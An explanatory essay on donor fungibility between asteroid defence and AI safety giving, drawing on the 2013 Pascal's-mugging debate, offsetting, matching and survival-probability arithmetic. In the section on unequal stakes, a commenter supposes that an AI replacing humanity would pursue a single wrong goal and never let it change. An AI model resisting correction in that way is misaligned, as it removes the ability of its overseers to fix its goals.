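# Fungibility of donations across existential-risk causes and its effect on prioritisation

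## Existential-risk giving and where the question arose

Money is fungible between two causes if money that would go to one can go to the other instead. People who rank causes against each other usually assume this, since the purpose of a ranking is to move money from lower-ranked causes to higher-ranked ones. But some money doesn't move, because some donors care about only one risk and some charities have promised to spend a gift on the project the donor named.

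Existential-risk giving aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A standard example is the risk from an asteroid as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs. Because much the same thing is at stake in each catastrophe, a donor might treat all such giving as one pool and send money wherever it most reduces the odds of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, relied on a similar view in a comment on a March 2013 blog post, though he admitted in the same sentence that it does not hold for every donor.

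### Expected value, the next dollar and the mugger

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky was commenting on Steven Kaas's post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), which uses the example of an invented charity that hopes to develop "metawidgets". There is a 0.4999 chance that metawidgets are impossible, for a return of 0, a 0.5 chance that they are good for something like repairing printers, for a return of 1, and a 0.0001 chance that they cure lung cancer, for a return of 100. The expected value is 0 + 0.5 + 0.01, or 0.51. Nearly all of it comes from repairing printers, because the cure is a hundred times better but five thousand times less likely.

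In Pascal's mugging, however, a vast promised payoff outweighs, in expected value, an absurdly small probability of getting it. Yudkowsky introduced the case in a post that LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* page lists under October 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A stranger in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is even one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet yields a thousand happy days in expectation, which is more than enough to justify the trade on expected value. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the case differs from Pascal's wager about God in that it involves nothing infinite, so the known paradoxes of infinity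 cannot explain it away.

Donors also need to distinguish the average good done per dollar from marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar. Kaas, for example, credited past asteroid surveys with a good return but added that future programmes would probably do less well, because the most valuable searching was over. For existential risk, the natural measure is risk reduction per dollar, the fall in the probability of catastrophe that one more dollar brings about. This number is tiny for every project, good or bad. Kaas compared the situation to political campaigns and medical research, where hardly any single dollar or hour changes the result, yet nobody thinks the effort absurd for that reason. Donors should worry instead about low-probability interventions, which are very unlikely to make the difference between catastrophe and survival even when the whole effort is counted.

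### Asteroids and artificial intelligence

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, reviewed spending on asteroid defence as a yardstick for spending on AI. In 2005 the US Congress required NASA to find and track at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money for it. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid and changed its path; the asteroid posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. The European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in 2024. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, while Hera cost about $398 million. The two agencies appear to account for the vast majority of the world's spending, so most of the money in this cause comes from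 taxpayers.

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. In 2013 the field was much smaller and relied heavily on private donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was one of the few organisations working on it. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), a fundraising appeal, listed the institute's recent output for donors: a paper comparing decision algorithms, a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk, an ebook, and a second research workshop, with a third under way. It also listed Kaas's post, because MIRI had paid for it. The field has since expanded to include experiments on trained models, in which researchers test for dangerous abilities, study how the models work internally and try ways of training them to behave as intended.

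Chevalier puts the annual odds of an asteroid impact that NASA would class as a "possible collapse of civilization" at about 1 in 700,000, or roughly 1 in 7,000 per century. The annual odds of an impact causing a local disaster with mass casualties are about 1 in 20,000. Kaas estimated the risk at one in a million per century. He counted only impacts on the scale of the dinosaurs' asteroid, which happen about once in a hundred million years, and assumed for simplicity that each would end humanity and that nothing smaller would. Most of the gap between the two century figures comes from which impacts they include. Chevalier's figure probably overstates the existential risk, because people might recover from a collapse of civilisation, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe.

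For AI, unlike asteroids, there is no record of past impacts to count, so estimates of the risk are judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six. AI was the largest single contributor, at one in ten, compared with one in a million for asteroids and comets. Those figures are now dated. In the forum thread *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a commenter cited the one in six figure to ask whether an organisation that collects lifetime giving pledges should discount them for the chance of catastrophe, but doubted that the figure was still representative. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Individual estimates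 vary enormously, and Chevalier notes that even the asteroid odds fall within the range that experts have given for extinction by AI.

On most of these estimates, AI is the greater danger by a factor of hundreds or more. But a donor also has to consider how much of each danger the next dollar would remove, so it should not necessarily go to AI. Asteroid defence has advantages that work on AI risk lacks: engineers know what they are trying to do, DART showed that they can do it at least once, and Chevalier thinks the chance of deflecting an asteroid detected years ahead may eventually come close to certainty.

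Kaas tried to compare asteroid surveys with international aid in a single calculation. Surveys costing about $100 million had ruled out an imminent extinction-level impact. If the chance of such an impact in a century is one in a million, removing that risk saves about 10,000 existing lives in expectation. Each $10,000 therefore saves, in expectation, one existing life and a ten-billionth of humanity's whole future. Surveys save lives only if someone also pays to deflect any dangerous asteroid they find, but Kaas judged deflection so unlikely to be needed that its cost hardly mattered. International aid saved a life for about $1,000, so the surveys beat aid only for a donor who values that fraction of the future at about ten present lives or more.

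For AI, Kaas used a figure from a talk by Anna Salamon, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who had estimated that each dollar of research saved eight lives. That is about 80,000 times the figure for asteroid surveys. The estimate deserves little trust as it stands, because it came from someone inside the field and Kaas himself guessed that it was too high, though not by the four orders of magnitude that would bring AI research down to the level of aid. He also saw that the comparison with aid was uneven, since it compared charities that hand out mosquito nets with research into which policies would help. Still, donors had only rough estimates of this kind, and the quarrel was over how far to believe them.

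### The exchange of 2013

It had begun two years earlier. GiveWell (2011), an organisation that recommends charities on the strength of evidence, published a post on 18 August 2011 by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky objected to donors who multiply out a string of guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest number. His remedy was to treat each such number as a noisy measurement and to combine it with a prior, a starting belief about how much good charities generally do. In the simplest version the prior centres on zero with standard deviation *s*, the estimate is *x* with an error of standard deviation *e*, and the corrected estimate is

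*x* · *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

In one of Karnofsky's examples, *s* and *e* both equal 1, and the correction halves an estimate of 10 to 5. If the error were ten times larger, the same estimate would shrink to about 0.1. The correction therefore gives almost no weight to wild claims based on poor evidence, and Karnofsky offered this as a way to avoid Pascal's mugging.

Existential-risk charities make large claims on evidence that is hard to check, so the correction seemed to threaten the case for funding them. Kaas replied on 17 March 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. He accepted that the correction shrinks the estimates, but argued that it shrinks them enough to matter only if the donor starts out almost certain that such returns cannot exist. In the example above, the prior makes a true value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of zero. Kaas thought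 nobody had grounds for that much confidence. He did not conclude that donors should support the first charity to promise huge returns, and he listed reasons not to, including organisations' tendency to overrate their own work.

Karnofsky replied in the comments, largely agreeing. In his view, the chance of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor recommends it. He had never held that his correction defeats the case for existential-risk charity in general, only the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that it can make an impact. He and Kaas probably disagreed about whether MIRI had such an argument. He added that "a lot of readers" took arguments of the Pascal's-mugging type as enough to show that a giving opportunity was outstanding, though he did not think Kaas was one of them.

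Yudkowsky replied that he had coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging" as a label for what he thought was a fallacy, and that he was fairly sure a large majority of LessWrong's readers would not pay the mugger. He had publicly told advocates of existential-risk work not to argue from low probabilities of large impacts, and he gave two reasons. The first was that interventions with at least a medium probability of success exist, and these will "knock any low-probability interventions off the table" if the money is "genuinely fungible". He allowed that people who give to anti-asteroid efforts "cannot be persuaded to just donate to FAI instead". FAI stood for "Friendly AI", his name at the time for advanced AI that is safe by design. The second reason was that it is bad manners in argument to insist that the conclusion holds however small the probability gets, because someone who does so has stopped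 listening to evidence about what the probability is.

Karnofsky wanted every charity to bear a burden of proof, including those concerned with the whole future, and he suspected that talk of enormous stakes exempted some of them. Yudkowsky was defending the case for his own field against the charge that it rested on a trick. In another thread he promised to disown, on MIRI's behalf, any argument that put the chance of Friendly AI saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less, because he would not take up a long project at such odds himself.

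Neither produced a count of how many people really reason like the mugger's victim. Another commenter thought that any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar" would treat it as Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky stressed in a related discussion that low probabilities, not large payoffs, make an argument Pascalian, so part of the disagreement was over what the term means. The blog Slate Star Codex, also sympathetic to the AI-risk movement, later sided with Yudkowsky in an answer to the journalist Dylan Matthews. It asserted, also without a count, that the movement neither depends on such arguments nor uses them very often.

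The thread also left the two disagreeing about what the cause was. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), in *Conversation on existential risk*, were still discussing this the following January. Karnofsky preferred the term "global catastrophic risks" and doubted that a sharp line separates these from existential risks. The choice of category affects the comparison with asteroids. A donor who counts every global catastrophe has reason to care about impacts well short of extinction, and Chevalier gives those a much higher probability than Kaas's one in a million.

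The remark about asteroid donors got far less attention than the rest. Yet Yudkowsky's first reason depends on it, because a better intervention can displace a worse one only where both compete for the same money. He gave no evidence that asteroid donors are as immovable as he said, and he did not consider what their advisers should recommend. It remains open whether these donors' money can move to another cause and, if it cannot, whether the low-probability intervention should be reconsidered for them.

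## Four ways a donation can be fungible

Yudkowsky's remark about asteroid donors was about persuasion: whether someone who gives to asteroid defence would agree to give to AI safety instead. But money can also move between the two causes without the donor agreeing to anything, or even knowing. Writers on philanthropy use "fungible" for several of these movements, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. Take a sum that would go to asteroid defence, with AI safety as the alternative. It could be fungible in four ways:

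1. Before the gift, the donor would switch the sum to AI safety if someone offered a good reason. This is a redirectable donation.
2. The donor gives the sum to asteroid defence, and the charity that receives it moves unrestricted money of its own from asteroid defence to AI safety.
3. The donor gives the sum to asteroid defence, and other funders respond by giving less to asteroid defence and more to AI safety.
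4. The sum is public money, and a government has the power to move it from an asteroid programme to an AI safety programme.

Offsetting, or "funging", covers the responses of both the charity and other funders. It happens after the gift and depends on their plans, whereas redirectability depends on what the donor is willing to do.

GiveWell's *"Room for more funding" continued* (2009) describes offsetting inside a charity. Smile Train pays for cleft surgery in developing countries, and GiveWell believed the charity had more money for surgery than suitable doctors could use. If a donor restricted a gift to surgery, Smile Train would probably honour the restriction and spend the unrestricted money this freed on research or free educational materials, so the gift would in effect fund those instead.

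GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares offsetting between funders to a wedding list. Once one guest has bought the couple a toaster, the other guests spend their money on something else. Similarly, a grant for vaccinations may replace money that a government would have spent on them, and the government can then spend that money on a lower priority.

Economists who study foreign aid use "fungible" for a mixture of these cases. *Is it time to 'decolonise' the fungibility debate?* (2019) defines aid as fungible when money intended for one expenditure ends up financing a different one. If a foreign donor pays for clinics and the government shifts its own health money to schools, the government acts like a charity that offsets a restricted gift. It can do this only because it has the power to move money between public budgets. A legislature has that power even without an outside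 donor, so the two cases are worth distinguishing.

### Four test cases

The table shows which kinds of fungibility hold in four simple cases, again with AI safety as the other cause.

| Case | Would the donor redirect it? | Could the recipient offset it? | Could other funders offset it? | Could a government move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid enthusiast gives to an asteroid-only charity | No | No | Yes, if some of them fund both causes | No |
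| The same person makes a restricted gift to an institute working on several risks | No | Yes, if unrestricted money was going to asteroids | Yes, if some of them fund both causes | No |
| A cause-neutral donor gives to a fund covering several risks | Yes | There is no restriction to offset | Yes | No |
| A legislature pays for a space telescope | There is no private donor | Not in favour of AI safety | Unlikely | Yes, when it writes the budget |

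Suppose the enthusiast gives $1,000 to the asteroid-only charity and would never give to AI safety. The charity has no AI programme, so it can only shift money between projects such as telescopes and deflection research. But if a foundation that supports both causes had planned to give the charity $10,000 and now gives $9,000 because of the gift, it has $1,000 more for AI safety. This can happen only if a funder of both causes pays attention to the charity's budget.

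Next, the same person gives $50,000 to an institute that works on several risks, and restricts the gift to asteroids. The institute had planned to spend $500,000 of unrestricted money, $100,000 on asteroids and $400,000 on AI safety. If its managers think $100,000 is the right amount for asteroids, they can spend the restricted $50,000 there and move $50,000 of unrestricted money from asteroids to AI safety. The asteroid budget is still $100,000, and the AI safety budget rises to $450,000. The institute has kept its word and the donor has not changed their mind, but the gift has added $50,000 to AI safety and nothing to asteroids.

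As GiveWell pointed out, a charity can offset a restricted gift only to the extent that it has unrestricted money in the programme. A restricted gift of $150,000 would raise the institute's asteroid budget to at least $150,000, so managers could move no more than $100,000 to AI safety. Managers may also choose not to offset. Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, guessed that perhaps half of charities would spend more on a programme because donors had earmarked money for it, even where they could undo the effect, but he said he had no first-hand knowledge. GiveWell thought that restrictions seldom make a difference.

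A cause-neutral donor supports whichever cause offers the greatest risk reduction per dollar. If this donor gives to a fund covering several risks, the gift is redirectable, because the fund's managers can spend it where they like. Other funders may still adjust their own giving in response. The forum post *Despite billions of extra funding* considers what a small donor can add at the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, after an $11 million grant from the much larger funder Open Philanthropy. It concludes that small donors should be able to roughly match large ones in effectiveness. That conclusion can hold even if Open Philanthropy reduces its next grant by the amount of the small gift. It would spend the difference on something else it thought worthwhile, so a donor who shared its values would lose little, although the asteroid enthusiast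 could lose the gift's entire intended effect.

NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA is building to find dangerous asteroids, is a good example for public money. Congress provided $300 million for it in fiscal year 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to the Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The same annual spending bill funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research that year, and up to $10 million to the center's work.

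While legislators were writing the bill, they could have moved money from the telescope to AI testing. NASA could not do this after the president signed the bill on 23 January 2026. Riccard and Fiorentino (2023), in *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*, explain that a US agency can generally shift money between programmes within one account, unless a statute restricts this, but needs specific legal authority to move it to another account or agency. Money for the telescope might therefore go to a different space mission, but not to AI safety. Legislators make this choice again every year. In May 2026, a House committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in the next budget, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists.

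Legislators who have the power to move the money won't necessarily use it. Even a legislator who thought AI was the greater danger might vote to cut the telescope and then see the savings go to a Mars mission. For public money, an adviser has to consider both what the law allows and what a majority would agree to.

### The kind of fungibility in Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's argument is about redirectable donations, because an intervention that is more likely to succeed can attract a donor's money only if the donor is willing to compare the options.

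Most writing on funging is about something other than redirectable donations. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses the word for spending on a programme that crowds out money from other sources, and estimates what governments and aid agencies would have done without the charity. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, separates two questions in an analysis of groups that raise money for other charities. If such a group raises $20 for a charity, the first question is whether that $20 displaces money from other funders. The second, which is the one about redirectable donations, is what the people who gave the $20 would otherwise have done with it, such as giving it to another charity, saving it or spending it on themselves.

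Evidence that charities offset restricted gifts therefore does not show that donors are open to persuasion. Even if a donor cannot be persuaded, their money may have its effect somewhere other than where they wanted.

Through offsetting, a stubborn donor's gift to asteroid defence can end up supporting AI safety, but only if a charity or foundation already had flexible money in asteroid defence that it can withdraw. If it did, it probably thought some asteroid work worth funding alongside AI safety. Suppose instead that asteroid defence is a low-probability intervention and that flexible donors give all their money to likelier ones, as Yudkowsky's argument implies they should. The stubborn donor's gift then displaces nothing, and all of it goes to additional asteroid work. Offsetting therefore redirects less of stubborn donors' money the more closely flexible donors follow the argument.

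Offsetting also moves money towards whatever cause the people with flexible money prefer, whether or not it is the better one. Managers who cared more about asteroids could offset a gift restricted to AI safety, just as the institute offset the enthusiast's gift. *Is it time to 'decolonise' the fungibility debate?* makes a similar point about aid, where researchers have usually treated fungibility as a fault. It counts the shift as good if the next dollar does more in its new use than in the intended one, and bad if it does less. In one of its examples, the World Bank paid for health projects in some provinces of Vietnam on the understanding that the government would move its own money to the others.

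### Room for more funding, counterfactual impact and matching

Room for more funding is the amount a charity can still use well on a programme. A lack of room can cause offsetting, as GiveWell believed it would at Smile Train, but either can occur without the other. The institute might have had good uses for another $50,000 in asteroid work but still moved its own money out because its managers preferred AI safety. If the asteroid-only charity has run out of useful projects, the enthusiast's $1,000 may sit unspent in its bank account, and no money would move to another cause. GiveWell uses "room for more funding" more broadly, for the question of what an additional donation to a charity results in, and offsetting is part of the answer.

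Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a gift and what would have happened without it. To work it out, a donor needs to know where displaced money goes and also how much good it does there. The Malaria Consortium, a charity that GiveWell recommends, gives children preventive malaria medicine. In 2024 GiveWell put the chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for this programme in its place at 65 percent in Togo and 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria. It also estimated that money from one of them, the Global Fund, would do about 14 percent as much good in its other uses. If that figure holds for both funders, and no one else would step in, a dollar in Togo achieves

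0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 ≈ 0.44

of what it would achieve if nobody else were willing to pay. In Sokoto the result is about 0.83. If the displaced money did equal good elsewhere, both results would be 1, although the chance of displacement would be the same as before. A GiveWell employee conceded in the comments that such probabilities are "necessarily subjective guesses".

*The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*, another forum post, argues that a charity's impact depends largely on what its donors would otherwise have done with their money. Its author had worked at charities that often received 80 percent or more of their money from a single funder, and thought such large funders might well have found another highly effective use for it.

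In *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), Jeff Kaufman considers how different the alternative must be before a donation counts as "counterfactual". He imagines promising $50 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, if another person does some task. He then lists ten things the promiser might do with the money if the task is left undone, ranging from giving it to the foundation anyway to setting fire to it. The options in between include giving it to another mosquito-net charity, giving it to the foundation a year later and spending it on a restaurant meal. Kaufman accepted only the restaurant meal and the fire, because only then can the other person reason as if the task had caused the donation. In July 2026 he added one more acceptable alternative, a gift to a charity that the donor thinks is far less effective. He also wondered whether the standard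 was too strict for anyone to meet.

By this standard, a donation may fail to be counterfactual because it is redirectable. A cause-neutral donor who would otherwise give the $50 to an equally good charity adds nothing. The asteroid enthusiast who skips a restaurant meal to give $50 does add $50, even though nobody could persuade them to give it to AI safety.

Donation matching, in which a funder promises to add money in proportion to what others give, can conceal offsetting. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* describes a foundation that finds a charity $5 million short. The foundation offers to match donations up to $2.5 million, but also plans to cover whatever is still missing. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation adds $1 million in matching and then another $3 million. If the public gives $2 million, it adds $2 million and then $1 million. The charity receives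 $5 million either way. Each dollar donated, up to $2.5 million, saves the foundation a dollar, although donors believe it brings in a second one. Only donations beyond that amount leave the charity with more money. In a 2011 post, GiveWell warned that the more outside money donors think they are drawing in, the more likely it is that someone else is drawing in theirs.

A genuine match has the opposite effect to offsetting. Suppose a foundation matches gifts to asteroid defence with money it would otherwise spend on AI safety. The enthusiast's $1,000 then brings another $1,000 into asteroid defence, and AI safety loses that amount. The enthusiast sees this as doubling the gift. A donor who thinks the two causes equally good per dollar gains nothing from the match, because the foundation's $1,000 would have done as much good in AI safety.

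## The argument that likelier interventions should get the money

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of his first reason in a separate 2013 post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He wrote that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a larger chance of an equally huge effect, and people should worry about that one instead. He expected such projects to exist because several prospective technologies could change humanity's future, including artificial intelligence, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. Elsewhere he added that if no such project exists, someone ought to start one.

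Applied to a donor, the argument runs as follows:

1. About as much is at stake in one existential catastrophe as in another.
2. Donors who want to prevent existential catastrophe should therefore rank interventions by risk reduction per dollar.
3. Some intervention has a far better chance of preventing catastrophe than the low-probability interventions have.
4. The donor's money can go to either.
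5. So the low-probability interventions should get none of it.

Step 4 fails for donors who will fund only one cause, as Yudkowsky conceded. The other steps are open to question even for donors who will fund any cause.

### Why the size of the future drops out

Let *V* be the value that humanity would lose in a catastrophe. Project 1 costs *c*₁ dollars and lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ₁. Project 2 costs *c*₂ dollars and lowers it by Δ₂. The expected value of a dollar is *V* · Δ₁ / *c*₁ in one project and *V* · Δ₂ / *c*₂ in the other, and a donor can compare them by dividing:

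(*V* · Δ₁ / *c*₁) ÷ (*V* · Δ₂ / *c*₂) = (Δ₁ / *c*₁) ÷ (Δ₂ / *c*₂)

*V* cancels out of a comparison between two projects. Suppose each costs $1 million, and the first lowers the risk by one in a million while the second lowers it by one in a billion. The first is a thousand times better whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10⁵², Bostrom's figure for a humanity that settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander 2015), the Slate Star Codex post that answered Matthews, was responding to an argument built on that figure.

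The cancellation offers a way around Pascal's mugging. The mugger can make handing over any wallet worthwhile by raising *V*, because the value of the wallet's other uses doesn't change. But a larger *V* raises the value of two existential-risk projects in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect a donor's choice between them, though it can affect a choice between existential risk and other kinds of charity. The benefit of giving a child a mosquito net doesn't depend on how large the future is, so Kaas's comparison between asteroid surveys and aid depended on how many present lives a donor would trade for a small part of the future.

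One of Alexander's readers proposed a test case, a fundraiser for the Anti-Lizard People Institute who believes that lizard people control the world's governments and plan to wipe out humanity. The fundraiser argues that even an extremely unlikely threat of extinction is worth fighting. Alexander replied that fighting lizard people was not the most effective way to save the future, without claiming that the chance was too small to count. He said a donor who cared about the future should favour likelier ways of protecting it, taking into account how much another dollar would help each one.

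### Asteroid risk and AI risk in one calculation

Suppose that risk *i* has probability *p*ᵢ over the coming century and that the risks are independent. Humanity's chance of survival is then

*S* = Π(1 − *p*ᵢ),

the product of its chances of escaping each risk. Take just two risks at Ord's estimates, 10⁻⁶ for asteroids and 0.1 for AI. Then *S* = 0.999999 × 0.9 = 0.8999991. Ending the asteroid risk altogether would raise *S* to 0.9, a gain of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The gain falls slightly short of 10⁻⁶ because in one case out of ten AI would have destroyed humanity anyway.

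AI safety work could produce the same gain by lowering the AI risk by about 9 × 10⁻⁷, from 10 percent to 9.99991 percent, a relative reduction of about nine parts per million. Chevalier's figure for impacts that could end civilisation is much higher, at 1 in 7,000 per century. On that figure, ending the asteroid risk would add about 0.00013 to the chance of survival, and AI safety work would match it by lowering the AI risk to about 9.987 percent.

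So far the calculation leaves out cost. If $100 million could end the asteroid risk at Ord's estimate, AI safety would be the better choice only if the same sum lowered the AI risk by more than nine parts per million. Nobody can measure the AI risk anywhere near precisely enough to confirm that a $100 million programme had achieved such a small reduction.

The product also shows that the size of one risk affects the value of reducing another. Ending the asteroid risk adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ if the AI risk is 10 percent, 10⁻⁶ if it is zero, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ if it is 50 percent. An analyst who looked at asteroids alone would get the figure slightly wrong, but not by enough to change many rankings.

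The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck described a more serious interaction in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They considered a society that could pay to avert several catastrophes, each of which would greatly reduce its consumption. Paying to avert one leaves people with less to live on, so paying to avert the next hurts them more. The society may therefore do better to leave some projects undone, even if each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. This interaction matters when the projects would use up a sizeable share of an economy's consumption. Asteroid surveys and AI safety research cost far too little for that, so a donor choosing between them can ignore the interaction.

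### Unequal stakes

If the two catastrophes would destroy different amounts of value, *V*₁ and *V*₂, the values no longer cancel, and the comparison gains a factor of *V*₁ / *V*₂. A donor who cares only about people now alive can still treat the stakes as equal if both catastrophes would kill everyone, as can a donor who cares about the whole future if both would end it.

The stakes are harder to treat as equal if people might recover from an asteroid impact, or if something of value might outlast humanity. In the comments on *Stop Adding Zeroes*, one reader asked why remote descendants unlike us should count but an AI that replaced humanity shouldn't. If the AI does count, extinction by AI might be a smaller loss than extinction by asteroid. Another reader answered that such an AI would pursue a single wrong goal and never allow it to change, which this reader found much less attractive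 than a future of many individuals with their own desires.

Timing also matters to anyone who discounts the future. A third commenter suggested using an annual rate of 3.5 percent, common in economic appraisals. At that rate, preventing a catastrophe fifty years from now counts for less than a fifth as much as preventing an equally bad one today. A donor who expected AI to become dangerous within a decade, and thought an asteroid equally likely to strike in any year of the century, would therefore give extra weight to AI.

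Yudkowsky proposed a measure that avoids these complications. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he suggested comparing projects by how much they raise the "probability of an ok outcome", meaning a happy intergalactic civilisation. This measure treats every other outcome as equally bad. A donor who thinks that some failures are much worse than others, or that a modest future confined to Earth would be worth having, needs a finer scale.

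The larger the gap between two projects in risk reduction per dollar, the less it matters that one catastrophe would be worse than the other. If one project reduces risk a thousand times more per dollar, the ranking reverses only if the catastrophe it addresses is less than a thousandth as bad as the other. If it reduces risk only three times more per dollar, a modest difference in severity is enough to reverse the ranking.

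### Projects that could backfire

Risk reduction per dollar has to account for any risk that a project creates. For example, technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also be used to push one towards it. Founders Pledge's *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024) traces this idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s (SSSBs are "small solar system bodies", such as asteroids and comets). The astronomer Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s. The natural risk is so low that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh it. If deflection technology removed a natural risk of one in a million per century but added a two-in-a-million chance that someone would use it to destroy humanity, it would increase the overall risk.

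*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* nevertheless concludes that Sagan and others overstated the danger. An attacker would have to make the asteroid hit Earth, and probably a particular part of it, which takes far better targeting than making it miss. The attack would also take months at best from decision to impact, and a defender with similar technology could push the asteroid away again. States with nuclear weapons would gain little from such a clumsy weapon, and a group that wanted to kill everyone could find cheaper means, such as contagious biological weapons.

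These are good reasons to think misuse is unlikely, but they don't establish that its probability is below one in a million, the level that matters for the comparison with Ord's figure. Surveys avoid most of the problem because telescopes can't deflect asteroids. A donor worried about misuse could therefore fund detection and leave deflection until someone finds a dangerous object.

AI safety research could backfire as well. Commenters on *Stop Adding Zeroes* suggested that it might draw more people into AI and bring dangerous systems sooner, or produce a solution that reassured people but didn't work. Alexander replied that without a particular reason to expect harm, the unintended effects of an action should roughly cancel out, so work aimed at reducing a risk should be more likely to help than to hurt.

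That is a sensible starting point, but the commenters had given specific reasons, and these can change the result when the gains are small. Suppose $100 million of research lowers the AI risk by 20 parts per million through its findings but raises it by 15 parts per million by speeding up development. The net gain is 5 parts per million, less than the 9 needed to match eliminating the asteroid risk.

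### A project's chance and a dollar's chance

The "far better chance" in step 3 could mean the chance that a whole effort succeeds or the chance that a single dollar makes the difference. Yudkowsky was thinking of whole efforts when he wrote about medium probabilities, but step 2 ranks interventions by the effect of a dollar.

Yudkowsky addressed the difference in a note at the end of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He explained that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applies to large-scale projects. A donor choosing between two projects that both need money still has to estimate how much the next bit of effort would add to each one's chance of success. That increase will be very small even for an excellent project, because a large effort that must either succeed or fail spreads its chance of success over a great many dollars. He would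 call the case Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of the alternatives.

Suppose an AI safety effort costs $10 billion and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. On average, each dollar adds one chance in 200 billion of preventing it. A $1 million project with only one chance in 100,000 of preventing the same catastrophe adds an average of one chance in 100 billion per dollar, which is twice as much. Step 5 therefore doesn't follow just because one intervention is likelier to succeed. The next dollar must also reduce the risk more there than it would elsewhere.

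However, cheap long shots like this one may not take much money from larger efforts. If there is only one such project, it can use $1 million of a $10 billion budget, leaving $9.999 billion for AI safety. If donors could find 10,000 independent projects like it, they could fund them all for $10 billion, and the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 9.5 percent, so the projects together would no longer be a low-probability intervention.

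### High risk and the chance of averting it

People often defend AI safety against the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the risk from AI is high. In 2026 one writer objected that a high risk does not imply that a donor has a good chance of averting it. In the writer's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in a dark alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. The probability of hell is 50 percent, but the probability that paying the stranger will make any difference is tiny, so the offer is still a Pascal's mugging.

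The writer still thought individuals have a reasonable chance of making a difference, partly because nearly everyone is within a few introductions of the people who run governments and AI companies. A critic replied that the defence is fair when the question is what a government should do, since most people assume a government could lower the risk if it tried. The writer agreed. Another commenter pointed out that many tiny contributions can together reduce the risk by a large amount. If 10,000 people could do this, it would be foolish for all of them to stay out because each one's share was small.

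In the survival calculation, the 10 percent risk is an upper limit on how much AI safety could raise the chance of survival. That limit is 100,000 times the one for asteroid defence, so AI safety could do far more good in total, but the next dollar given to it would not necessarily do more good than a dollar given to asteroid defence.

Estimates of these chances are easy to distort. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

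Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that nothing in the physics of the time justified an estimate as low as Fermi's ten percent. He suspected that Fermi would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer, and one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi to object to one percent as well. He also warned against the popular method of making anything look improbable by listing all the steps that must go right and ignoring other routes to the same result. Advocates can inflate estimates just as easily, so his warning is a reason to distrust convenient numbers on either side.

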